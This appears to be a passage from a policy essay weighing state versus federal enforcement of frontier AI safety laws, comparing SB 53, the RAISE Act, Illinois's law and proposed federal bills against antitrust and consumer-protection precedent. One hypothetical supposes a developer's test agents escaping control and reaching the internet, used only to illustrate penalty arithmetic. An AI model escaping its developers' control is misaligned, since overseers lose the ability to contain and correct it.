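*Federalism in Antitrust* argues that the states' involvement made the Microsoft lawsuit longer, the settlement more complicated and the legal costs higher. In *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025), Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said instead that the federal government had given up on breaking up the company and that some states took a different view of what the violation deserved. In 2002 the judge rejected most of what the states that refused to settle wanted. Massachusetts, the only state to pursue an appeal to the end, lost in 2004.

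Calkins (2003), in *Perspectives on State and Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, calls the Microsoft case "aberrant" and says that critics have generalized from it unfairly. He finds that the vast majority of state antitrust work draws on at least one of three strengths: knowledge of local markets, closeness to local institutions, and experience in getting money back to individuals. These strengths are a good reason for states to enforce antitrust law, but a poor reason for them to enforce frontier AI safety rules. The market for frontier models is national, the developers are not local institutions in most states, and the rules exist to prevent catastrophes, not to compensate people for them. Enforcing these rules looks more like the Microsoft case than like ordinary state antitrust work.

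Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks states have a weaker case for regulating AI than for regulating pork. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though farmers raise most of those pigs in other states. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier (2025) argues that farmers could comply without changing the product, because "a pig is a pig". He says a model trained to meet one state's requirements is a different model, and developers can't afford 50 separate training runs, so the strictest state's requirements would reach everyone.

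Frazier testified eleven days before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and his example doesn't describe the laws that California, New York and Illinois went on to adopt, none of which specifies how a developer must train a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement on the product itself. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan omit the shutdown requirement.

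One state can set policy for the others. New York's original bill would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, and legislators added a similar requirement to California's bill in July 2025, CSIS reports, but neither signed law contains it. Illinois then required independent audits. Because an audit of a model sold nationwide covers the same model used in every state, Illinois has in effect imposed on the country a requirement that two larger states considered and dropped. Newsom hoped for this kind of influence when he signed SB 53, California's law, which he described as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

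Illinois fits Posner's account only in part. The costs fall outside the state, where all the leading frontier developers have their headquarters, but so do many of the benefits. An audit that catches a dangerous model protects people in Ohio as much as people in Chicago. Rose points out that such spillovers should make states do too little, because no state captures the full benefit of policing a national market. She also expects states to pursue fines too aggressively, because they keep the money while the costs of over-deterrence spread to other states. The frontier laws cap fines so low that states have little incentive to pursue them, so doing too little seems the more likely mistake.

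### Do the three state laws contradict each other?

Critics also complain of inconsistency. This can mean that a company faces several rules of differing strictness, which is a nuisance, or that it faces rules it cannot obey at the same time, which would be a serious argument for a single enforcer.

The statutes were clearly written to resemble each other. All three use the same main thresholds, so they cover the same companies. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes a shared set of documents. A large developer publishes a safety framework, reviews it at least once a year, and publishes any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it also publishes a transparency report covering, among other things, the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the risk assessments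 behind the release.

The differences mostly concern what happens after publication.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
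| Independent audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule in each row, because none of the duties forbids what another requires. It reports every critical incident to each state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. It pays for an audit that meets Illinois's terms, protects whistleblowers everywhere, and files its ownership details in New York and Illinois. It also sends California a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

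A drawback of the shortest deadline is that a developer may not yet know what its model did after 72 hours, and a hurried report is more likely to contain mistakes that an enforcer can later call misleading. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). That should protect an honest first report in California, at least if courts read the exemption generously.

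Directly conflicting obligations are more likely to come from judges and settlements than from these statutes. A developer can satisfy several rules by following the strictest only when they differ in degree, as deadlines do. It could not comply with both if one state's settlement required it to keep all its test logs for investigators and another state's privacy order required it to delete them after a month. In the Microsoft case, one federal judge heard both the Justice Department and the holdout states and could ensure their demands were compatible. No single trial judge would normally hear both a California suit under SB 53 and a New York suit under the RAISE Act.

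The attorneys general could also read the same words differently. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that gives "meaningful" help to someone building a weapon. California might think a particular model has crossed that line while New York thinks it hasn't. The developer can again follow the stricter reading, but then California has decided the matter for New Yorkers. So the complaint about inconsistency often becomes Posner's complaint that the strictest state governs the rest.

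Stock (2025), in *State Antitrust Enforcement in the National Economy*, suggests that states should rely on federal law in antitrust cases that raise fundamentally national economic issues. This would remove differences between statutes but leave differences between enforcers.

### Elected enforcers, publicity and money

Many state attorneys general go on to run for governor, and critics think this distorts which cases attorneys general choose. Wright reproduces an example from the economist Fred McChesney. In 2002, states led by New York's Eliot Spitzer and Illinois's James Ryan, who was then running for governor, settled a case against Salton, the maker of the George Foreman grill, over its control of the prices that shops charged. The states had asked for hundreds of millions of dollars and accepted $8 million, or pennies per grill. They said it would be too difficult to identify the buyers,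 so the money went to states, local governments and charities for health or nutrition causes.

McChesney argues that economists see little harm in manufacturers setting resale prices and that federal enforcers would have had no interest in the case. But the practice was still automatically illegal under federal antitrust law in 2002, and the Supreme Court relaxed the rule only in 2007. So the Salton case might be an example of politicians chasing a famous brand, or of states enforcing a law that federal officials had stopped enforcing. Supporters of state enforcement want more cases of the second kind. The settlement is harder to defend than the decision to sue.

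Competitors can also take their complaints to whichever official is most sympathetic. Wright notes that in 2010 Microsoft, once the target of state antitrust suits, appeared to be behind an investigation of Google in Texas. AI companies can do the same. In December 2024, Meta wrote to California's attorney general urging him to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Rivals often know more about a company than any regulator does, so their tips are useful, but an office that depended on them would let them choose its targets.

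A federal enforcer would be less exposed to local companies but not free of these temptations. Rose reports criticism that the SEC and the Justice Department prefer headline-grabbing settlements with large public companies to cases against the individuals responsible. The heads of federal agencies are political appointees, and some of them have ambitions too. The financial motive depends partly on how a state funds its lawyers. Harry First (2005) explained to a federal commission on antitrust, in *Statement of Harry First*, that some states make their antitrust offices fund themselves from the legal fees they recover. Such an office has a direct reason to prefer cases that settle quickly. A legislature can remove this incentive by funding the office from general revenue, without taking away its power to sue.

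### Scarce expertise

Very few people can read a frontier developer's test records and tell whether the company followed its safety framework. AI companies pay such people far more than a state government can. If several offices each hire one or two of them, none may have a team good enough to challenge the company's own experts. A single agency could hire all of them and let them specialize. Harry First lists this kind of economy of scale among the arguments for centralization, along with lower compliance costs and the benefits of a consistent policy.

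Several enforcers could also slow the response to a serious incident. The engineers who understand what happened are the same ones who have to fix it, and four subpoenas on different schedules could keep them busy answering lawyers instead. This is probably the most practical reason for companies to want one investigator, and it applies even if every enforcer is competent and honest.

Harry First, a law professor at New York University, still favored having several enforcers. He argued that legislators can't easily judge whether an agency is doing good work, and that a second agency gives them something to compare it with. His preliminary data for 1995 to 2004, from a database that the states' own association helped to assemble, suggested that states brought more antitrust cases on their own than critics had assumed. He admitted that the data couldn't show whether there was too much enforcement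 or too little, but he guessed too little, because the states brought few cases and had few resources for policing a very large economy.

Comparing agencies' records would be less useful for frontier AI, because there may be only one or two serious incidents a year and it would take a long time to learn much from each record. A shared technical board of the kind Georgetown Law recommends would keep most of the economies of scale while letting several offices decide whether to sue. Posner would still object, because he also distrusts the states' motives for suing.

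### When Rose would accept several enforcers

Rose argues that a single federal enforcer is best for national securities fraud if officials simply try to serve the public, because extra enforcers add costs and no obvious benefit. When officials are less reliable than that, several enforcers can be better, but only if a federal enforcer with exclusive power would consistently do too little, the added enforcers would prevent more harm than they cost, and no reform of the federal enforcer would work better.

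In 2010 Rose thought it far from clear that securities enforcement met these conditions, and she doubted that more research would settle the matter. Her later article, *State Enforcement of National Policy*, argues that the critics and defenders of state enforcement are both right but that their accounts are incomplete, and it examines how the case for state enforcement varies by field.

Frontier AI currently meets the condition of federal under-enforcement because no federal agency has a frontier safety statute to enforce. It is much less certain that state enforcement prevents more harm than it causes. The caps on state penalties are too low to cause much over-deterrence on their own, but they may also be too low to deter much.

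The remaining condition depends on Congress. Rose proposes taking power from the states and improving the federal enforcer at the same time. A law that only took power from the states would leave frontier developers with no enforcer of safety rules. Creating a capable federal regulator might well be better than relying on three states, but Jung, who favors a national standard, describes Congress as gridlocked and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

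## The middle position: one national standard enforced at both levels

Rose wants fewer enforcers, while Andreessen Horowitz mostly wants fewer rules. Congress can decide separately how many rules to have and how many enforcers. For children's online privacy, it chose one federal rule and let both the FTC and the states enforce it. Frontier AI now has three state rules, each with its own enforcers. A single enforcer can also apply several rules, as on military bases, where federal prosecutors apply the surrounding state's criminal law to offenses that federal criminal law doesn't cover.

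The middle position in the AI debate copies the children's privacy arrangement. One national rule would replace the state rules, and state attorneys general could sue under it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed this in the Great American AI Act, a draft they released on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, describes the plan as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", so that the federal government isn't "a single point of failure".

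Companies would follow one set of rules. States would lose their own frontier laws, but Congress would turn the substance of those laws into national requirements that the states could still enforce. How much power the states would keep depends on procedural clauses about who must notify whom, who can halt whose case, and who sees the confidential reports. The FAQ cites two models, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Clean Air Act. Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets states enforce federal consumer finance law, is another useful comparison.

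### How existing laws coordinate federal and state suits

The mildest clause requires a state to notify federal regulators before suing. Under COPPA, the state must send the FTC notice and a copy of its complaint before filing, or at the time of filing if it can't do so earlier. Section 1042 requires a similar notice to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and to any federal regulator that supervises the company's finances. In that notice, the state must describe the alleged facts and say whether it sees a need to coordinate.

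Neither law sets a waiting period, but the Clean Air Act usually requires a state suing under its citizen-suit section to wait 60 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the polluter. During that time, the polluter can fix the problem and the EPA can prepare its own case. Sixty days would be a long wait if an AI model were still attacking other companies' systems.

A right to intervene lets the federal agency join the state's lawsuit. Under COPPA, the FTC can then argue any point that comes up, and appeal. Under section 1042, the Bureau can also move the case from state to federal court. An agency that intervenes can correct a state's legal argument or appeal a loss that the state would have accepted. It can't stop the state from appealing, so a right to intervene wouldn't have kept the states from taking the American Express case to the Supreme Court against the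 Justice Department's advice.

A bar or a stay goes further, because it lets a federal suit block or pause a state one. COPPA bars new state suits while an FTC case is pending but doesn't interrupt state suits that have already begun. Section 1042 has neither a bar nor a stay. In 2022 the Bureau published its interpretation that states could sue while the Bureau had its own case against the same company. It withdrew the interpretation in 2025 under new leadership, but the withdrawal didn't add a bar to the statute.

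The Clean Air Act has a more careful version, in which a government suit blocks a citizen suit only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Anyone whose suit is blocked may join the government's case in federal court.

Access to confidential reports matters a lot for frontier AI because the evidence is on the developer's servers. COPPA gives states no special access to information. Dodd-Frank gives state regulators access to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examination reports on a company if they promise to keep them confidential. The Clean Air Act comes closest to opt-in enforcement, in which states enforce the rules only if they choose to. States can apply to run much of the federal program, and the EPA runs it where a state doesn't.

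The Clean Air Act requires judges setting a penalty to consider what the violator has already paid for the same violation. This is weaker than Clopton's rule of deducting the earlier payment in full, since a judge can consider the payment and still impose a large penalty. COPPA reduces the problem of duplicate penalties by giving the enforcers different remedies. The FTC can seek civil penalties, while states mainly seek court orders and compensation for their residents.

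If a statute doesn't clearly say whether one enforcer's case bars another's, the courts have to decide. A Missouri electronics company, Harmon Industries, reported its own illegal dumping of solvents and settled with the state without paying a penalty. The EPA then sought more than $2 million under the federal hazardous waste law. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the state settlement barred the EPA's claim, but in 2002 another appeals court rejected its reasoning. After that, the same statute exposed a company to a second case in some parts of the country but not in others.

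The choice of court can also favor one side. Under COPPA, states sue in federal court, while Section 1042 lets a state sue in its own courts or in a federal court within its borders. Antitrust shows how much states care about where their cases are heard. Judges used to transfer states' federal antitrust cases to distant courts to be handled together with private suits. In 2022 Congress exempted the states from such transfers, and Texas soon got its advertising case against Google moved back from New York.

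Finally, a statute can limit who interprets the rule. The FTC writes the COPPA rule, and states must enforce it as written. Section 1042 generally lets states sue over unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct in consumer finance, but against a national bank they may enforce only the Bureau's written regulations, so they can't try new interpretations of those three vague terms on the largest banks. In return, if a majority of states pass resolutions asking for a new consumer protection rule, the Bureau must formally propose one. Under the Clean Air Act, challenges to nationwide rules go to a single appeals court in Washington, D.C., so regional appeals courts can't disagree about whether a rule is valid.

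Courts would still decide what a valid rule requires in a particular case. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so a federal regulator now has less power to keep those decisions consistent.

The Clean Air Act is an odd model for a single standard because it generally allows states to set stricter limits on factories and power plants than the EPA does. COPPA fits Obernolte and Trahan's proposal much better.

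### Three years of preemption, then a permanent version

The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Among the affected laws, Trahan's FAQ lists the frontier laws, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The bar would have expired after three years, to force Congress to revisit the subject. States could still have regulated how people use AI after its release, and ordinary product liability claims would have survived.

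Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Much of the criticism concerned the preemption clause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law.

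The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a Trahan press release reprinted by Capitol Releases. On July 23 they introduced the parts on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

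The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The June draft covered more subjects but would have expired after three years, while the July clause has no expiry date. California's law on training data would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk, and the state's whistleblower protections would probably survive too.

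The word "new" could also cause trouble, because California could argue that SB 53, which took effect before the federal act, imposes nothing new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office shows that the sponsors meant the clause to cover SB 53, since it lists that law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. A court that looked only at the statute's wording might not give that summary much weight.

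The bill's single standard mostly governs a company's procedures. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each large developer would write its own framework, so two developers could promise quite different precautions and both comply. A state suing over a broken promise would therefore enforce the company's own framework, much as California does under SB 53. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

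By the autumn, preemption was losing support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined preemption of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked the Senate for a federal floor that would leave states free to go further. One of those organizations, Public Knowledge, had also backed the July bill, so its support for a floor didn't rule out accepting some preemption in a compromise.

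Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today.

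Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes that bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised it for leaving room for states to set their own safeguards, though her party's leaders in the White House have been asking for something different. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

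Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared these three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. In the table, a dash marks a point their comparison doesn't cover.

| Bill | Who may sue | Penalties | What federal officials could stop | Effect on state laws |
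|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general | Civil penalties and injunctions | — | Bars state laws aimed at AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | U.S. Attorney General and states that opt in; only the U.S. Attorney General for emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | A state's lawsuit; a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date |
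| Draft circulated by Anthropic (October) | — | — | A model, but only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk | — |
| FRONTIER Act as revised (November) | — | — | A dangerous model | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act (December) | — | — | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December) | — | Civil penalties; liability when a model takes unintended actions against third parties | A model that the Commerce Secretary considers unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

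Trahan's revision of the July bill keeps the private verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, and it still has no binding federal safety standards. It no longer preempts stronger state laws, and Obernolte no longer sponsors it, though Trahan has said that she is still in talks with him. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss whether states can still opt in and sue, or whether a federal suit still halts a state's suit.

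Dropping preemption changes the bargain more than any of those clauses could. If the states kept their own frontier laws and could also enforce the federal one, as the attorneys general asked in September, companies would no longer have a single set of rules. The July text is therefore the best example of the middle position, even though its sponsors have moved on from it.

### One breach under the July text

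The July bill counts a developer as "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The state laws instead set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, so the federal bill would also cover a lab that spends heavily before it sells much.

On March 1 the developer's engineers learn that test agents have escaped their control. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. It files the report on March 24, 20 days late. The developer had also promised in its published framework to keep test agents off the internet, and it broke that promise for 60 days.

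Each day counts as a separate violation, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. The late report could therefore bring a penalty of up to $20 million, and the broken promise up to $60 million. Under SB 53, a court that counted each breach once could impose at most $2 million for both. The July bill would have weakened the states' power to write rules but let their lawyers seek much larger penalties.

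The bill lets each state attorney general opt in to receive the incident reports. If California and New York opt in and Ohio doesn't, California and New York get the reports, though the bill sets no deadline for passing them on. Ohio gets none and can't sue under the act, because only a state that has opted in can seek the penalty.

California decides to sue over both breaches. It sends its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary and can file the same day, since the bill, like COPPA, has no waiting period. The U.S. Attorney General may join the case and appeal the result.

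A month later, the U.S. Attorney General files a separate suit over the late report only. That automatically pauses California's claim about the late report, but its claim about the broken promise goes ahead. New York can't sue over the report while the federal case is pending, but it can still sue over the broken promise.

A drafting error might give New York's lawyers something to argue. The clause that bars new state suits under this part of the bill cites the paragraph on *state* suits when describing the federal suit. The equivalent clause in the part on private verifiers cites the correct paragraph. A judge would probably disregard the mistake.

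If a judge dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, the freeze lifts and California can continue. If the case ends in a $2 million judgment, the bill is unclear about whether California can. California would argue that the freeze lasts only while the federal case is pending. The developer would reply that the bill expressly revives a frozen claim only when there was no binding decision, so a binding decision must end California's claim. The developer's argument seems stronger to me as a reading of Congress's purpose. But the bar on new suits also lasts only while the federal case is pending, so New York might try to sue after the judgment.

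The bill also has no clause on penalties already paid. It subjects a developer to "a civil penalty" of up to $1 million per violation, and the developer would argue that this means one penalty, whoever collects it. A clause like the one in the Clean Air Act would at least require the second judge to take the first payment into account.

If the escaped agents were still a danger, the bill would allow a faster procedure that leaves the states out. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the U.S. Attorney General could enforce the order, in the federal court in Washington, D.C., with penalties of up to $10 million per day. One enforcer makes sense here because a developer with hours to shut down a model needs to know whose instructions to follow, and states could disagree about the right shutdown procedure.

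### Can a federal suit smother a state's case?

State officials have the most to fear from the freeze. Under the July text, an administration friendly to a developer could sue over a breach worth up to $80 million, settle for $1 million without winning or pressing the case hard, and probably end every state's claim under the act.

The holdout states in the Microsoft case had their own lawsuit, so a judge heard their argument that the federal settlement was too weak. Under the July bill, a state with a frozen claim would have no right to make that argument in court, which Posner would consider an improvement.

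Congress could keep most of the freeze's benefit and remove much of its danger. It could apply the freeze only while the federal government is diligently prosecuting its case (a condition borrowed from the Clean Air Act), let the affected states join that case, or lift the freeze after a year. None of these changes would let two courts decide the same claim at once, which the freeze is meant to prevent.

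The freeze also covers only suits under the federal act. The July bill preserves state laws of general application, so California could still have sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state might also have used the "unlawful" branch of its unfair competition law to seek state penalties for a violation of the federal act. Companies would surely fight that, since it would let a state avoid the notice, the freeze and the opt-in procedure.

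The opt-in procedure has a less obvious weakness. States opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary issues. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for several other sets of regulations, but says only that the Under Secretary "may" issue the ones on opting in. If they were never issued, a hostile administration could argue that no state had validly opted in, and therefore that no state could sue. Federal inaction might then block the state enforcement that the sponsors wanted as a protection against it. Congress could fix this by letting an attorney general opt in with a letter.

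Every state that opted in would read the same incident report as the Under Secretary, so state enforcement would matter mostly when federal officials read the report and did not act.

### Does opting in bring back the patchwork?

Companies that want uniformity have their own reason to dislike opt-in enforcement. If 20 states joined and 30 didn't, the standard would be national, but the risk of a lawsuit would depend on which attorneys general had joined. They might come mostly from one party, and the group could change after each election.

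This is a smaller problem than a patchwork of rules, because the developer would owe the same report by the same deadline however many states had joined. The number of states also wouldn't matter much to its legal risk. COPPA requires a state to have reason to believe that a violation has harmed or threatened its residents, but the July bill has no such requirement, so one active state could seek the full penalty for a breach anywhere in the country. A developer might well care more about how aggressively states enforce the rules than about how many can. In other fields, states have used such powers unevenly.

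Differences in interpretation are harder to dismiss. The July bill doesn't assign state suits to a particular court, so California, New York and Illinois could each sue in nearby courts, and three federal appeals courts could interpret "loss of control" in three different ways. Until the Supreme Court settled the question, a careful developer would follow the strictest interpretation, as it would under three separate state laws.

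Congress could send every suit under the act to one court, as the July bill does for emergency orders. Companies would get consistent rulings, and the judges would learn the technology. State attorneys general would probably resist, because they lobbied for the 2022 antitrust law so that they could keep their cases in their home courts.

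## Do states use the federal powers they are given?

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, one active state could have sought the full penalty for a breach anywhere in the country. Past practice suggests that at least one state usually would, though most wouldn't. Chopra and Frotman (2025), in *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*, count more than twenty statutes since 1976 that expressly let state attorneys general or state agencies act on violations of federal law, covering subjects from telemarketing to ticket-buying software. A minority of states bring most of the cases, and even those states mostly sue under their own laws.

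### Cases under federal law

Widman and Cox (2011), in *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority*, examined sixteen federal consumer protection laws that expressly allow state enforcement. They sorted the states' cases by year, whether one state or several had sued, and whether a federal agency took part. They found that states used their authority in a measured way and cooperated a lot with federal agencies. They concluded that fears of excessive or inconsistent state enforcement "have not been realized in actual practice".

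States that rarely sue under a federal statute are unlikely to over-deter anyone, which partly eases Rose's worry about too many enforcers, at least in consumer law. These states also add little of the extra deterrence that supporters of several enforcers want.

Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets states enforce federal consumer finance law, is probably the most important of these powers. Chopra and Frotman, who were the director and general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when they wrote about it, recommend copying it in other fields, including AI. But they count only about fifty state actions under it since 2010, or about four a year. The Bureau alone filed about 350 cases between 2011 and January 2024.

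All fifty states and the District of Columbia joined two of the fifty actions, both against mortgage companies. Only 23 states had taken part in any of the others. The Bureau joined fifteen of the fifty actions, and states brought the rest without it. Chopra and Frotman suggest that the total is low because states may expect more deference from state judges in cases under state law, and because their lawyers know state courts better.

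A state suit can still matter when the Bureau has already sued. The Bureau sued the student loan company Navient in January 2017, and Pennsylvania sued that October. Navient argued that the Bureau's case blocked the state's, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2020. Pennsylvania and dozens of other states settled in January 2022 for about $1.85 billion, most of it in canceled loans. The Bureau's case ended more than two years later, in September 2024, with a $120 million order.

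States were slower to use their health privacy power. In 2009 Congress let state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal health privacy rules, usually called HIPAA. Connecticut filed the first case in January 2010, against the insurer Health Net over a missing disk drive, and settled it for $250,000. The first joint suit, by twelve states against a medical software company, came almost nine years later. States have little incentive to sue under the federal law because it caps damages at $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. A state can often seek more under its own UDAP law, so states tend to add the federal claim to complaints based mainly on state law.

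The children's privacy rule took effect in April 2000, and Texas appears to have brought the first state cases under it in December 2007. The cases have since become much larger. In 2019 New York and the FTC settled with Google over YouTube for $170 million, and New York received $34 million of it. In October 2023, 33 states included children's privacy claims in a joint federal suit against Meta.

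Neither privacy law requires anyone to publish a count of state cases. Any total would also depend on whether it included suits like the one against Meta, which combines children's privacy claims with many others.

### Cases under state law

State offices spend far more of their effort on their own statutes. Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, tried to collect every case that the FTC, the Bureau and the states resolved in 2014 under laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Few states publish all of these cases, so the researchers sent open-records requests to every state, and all of them answered.

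They found 798 cases. Single states brought 671 of them, the FTC brought 94, and the Bureau brought 10. Enforcers from different jurisdictions acted together in the other 23, and a federal agency took part in 15 of those.

| Enforcer | Cases resolved in 2014 | Median revenue of company defendants | Median employees | Median compensation for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 671 | $460,000 | 5 | $15,000 |
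| FTC | 94 | $2 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 10 | $152 million | 3,165 | $21.2 million |
| Joint actions with up to 20 states | 16 | $1 million | 5 | $2.6 million |
| Joint actions with 42 or more states | 7 | $3 billion | 7,888 | $315 million |

The medians leave out defendants and payments for which the researchers had no figures. They still show that the typical state case is a suit against a very small business, usually one in the same state. In just over half of the single-state cases, the state sued only individuals or companies with no more than about six employees or $592,000 in revenue. The researchers point out that a one-shop children's bookstore near one of their homes is bigger than that.

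A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is very different from these defendants. The closest matches are the companies in the seven large joint actions, which included telecommunications and pharmaceutical firms. Single states sometimes sued big companies too. In 47 of the 671 cases (7%), the largest defendant had more than 400 employees or more than $166 million in revenue. But an attorney general whose staff mostly pursue local businesses will have little experience with opponents like an AI developer.

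Enforcement also varied widely by state. Nine states made little or no use of their laws that year, and four of them resolved no cases. Eleven others brought more than half of the single-state cases, mostly small ones. Another nine, including New York, Colorado, Iowa and Vermont, went after larger companies for more money and held most of the leadership roles in joint actions.

Larger states were not reliably more active. California, with the largest attorney general's office, resolved two cases, though one of them won $28.4 million for consumers. Virginia was among the nine least active states, while Vermont, a small state, was among the most ambitious. This is some reason to doubt that California will always lead on AI, but the study covered a single year, which may be unrepresentative, and left out California's local prosecutors, who bring many cases of their own.

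Joining a multistate action is a poor measure of how active a state is. Cox and colleagues note that a state may contribute nothing beyond a signature, and that refusing to sign could cost it millions of dollars. They therefore looked at which states sat on the committees that ran the cases. If 40 attorneys general announced a settlement with an AI developer, it would be more useful to know how many of their offices had investigated.

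Counts over longer periods also show many state cases and far fewer joint ones. In a 2019 study quoted by Open Casebook, Mattera and Baggaley compiled more than 7,600 cases by state attorneys general since 2000, of which 644 were multistate settlements. NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* (2021) puts the usual number of multistate settlements at 25 to 35 a year.

### When the Bureau retreated

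Supporters of state enforcement argue that states will step in when a federal enforcer withdraws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a test of that argument. Since President Trump returned to office in 2025, the bureau has dropped dozens of investigations and cases and tried to cut its workforce, according to States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026).

The states had been through a milder version of this before. Caton (2025) writes in *2025 State Enforcement Recap* that states led consumer credit enforcement until 2010, usually on tight budgets, and that the Bureau's arrival let them spend their money elsewhere. When federal enforcement seemed to weaken in Trump's first term, many states created or enlarged consumer credit divisions. Caton is a lawyer describing a trend and offers no measurements, but the account supports the worry that one enforcer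 will do less when it knows another is active. It also suggests that the first will do more when the other withdraws.

State caseloads under the UDAP laws rose between 2014 and 2018, but the compensation states won for consumers fell. Caseloads rose among states in general, including those that had not promised to fill the federal gap, so the federal retreat may not have been the cause.

The second retreat has been much deeper. States have taken over some of the cases that federal agencies abandoned, and New York has taken a disproportionate number of them. The table also includes one antitrust case, where the Justice Department was the agency that withdrew.

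| Case | What the federal enforcer did | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One, over interest on savings accounts | The Bureau dropped its suit in February 2025 | New York sued in May 2025 |
| Zelle, over fraud on the payment network | The Bureau dropped its suit against the operator and three large banks in March 2025 | New York sued the operator, but not the three banks, in August 2025 |
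| Credit Acceptance, over car loans | The Bureau withdrew in 2025 from a suit it had filed with New York | New York continued alone |
| Rocket Homes, over alleged kickbacks, and Vanderbilt Mortgage, over loans for manufactured homes | The Bureau dropped both suits in February 2025 | No comparable state suit appears to have followed |
| Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, over monopoly | The Justice Department settled in the first days of the trial in 2026 | 33 states and the District of Columbia continued and won |

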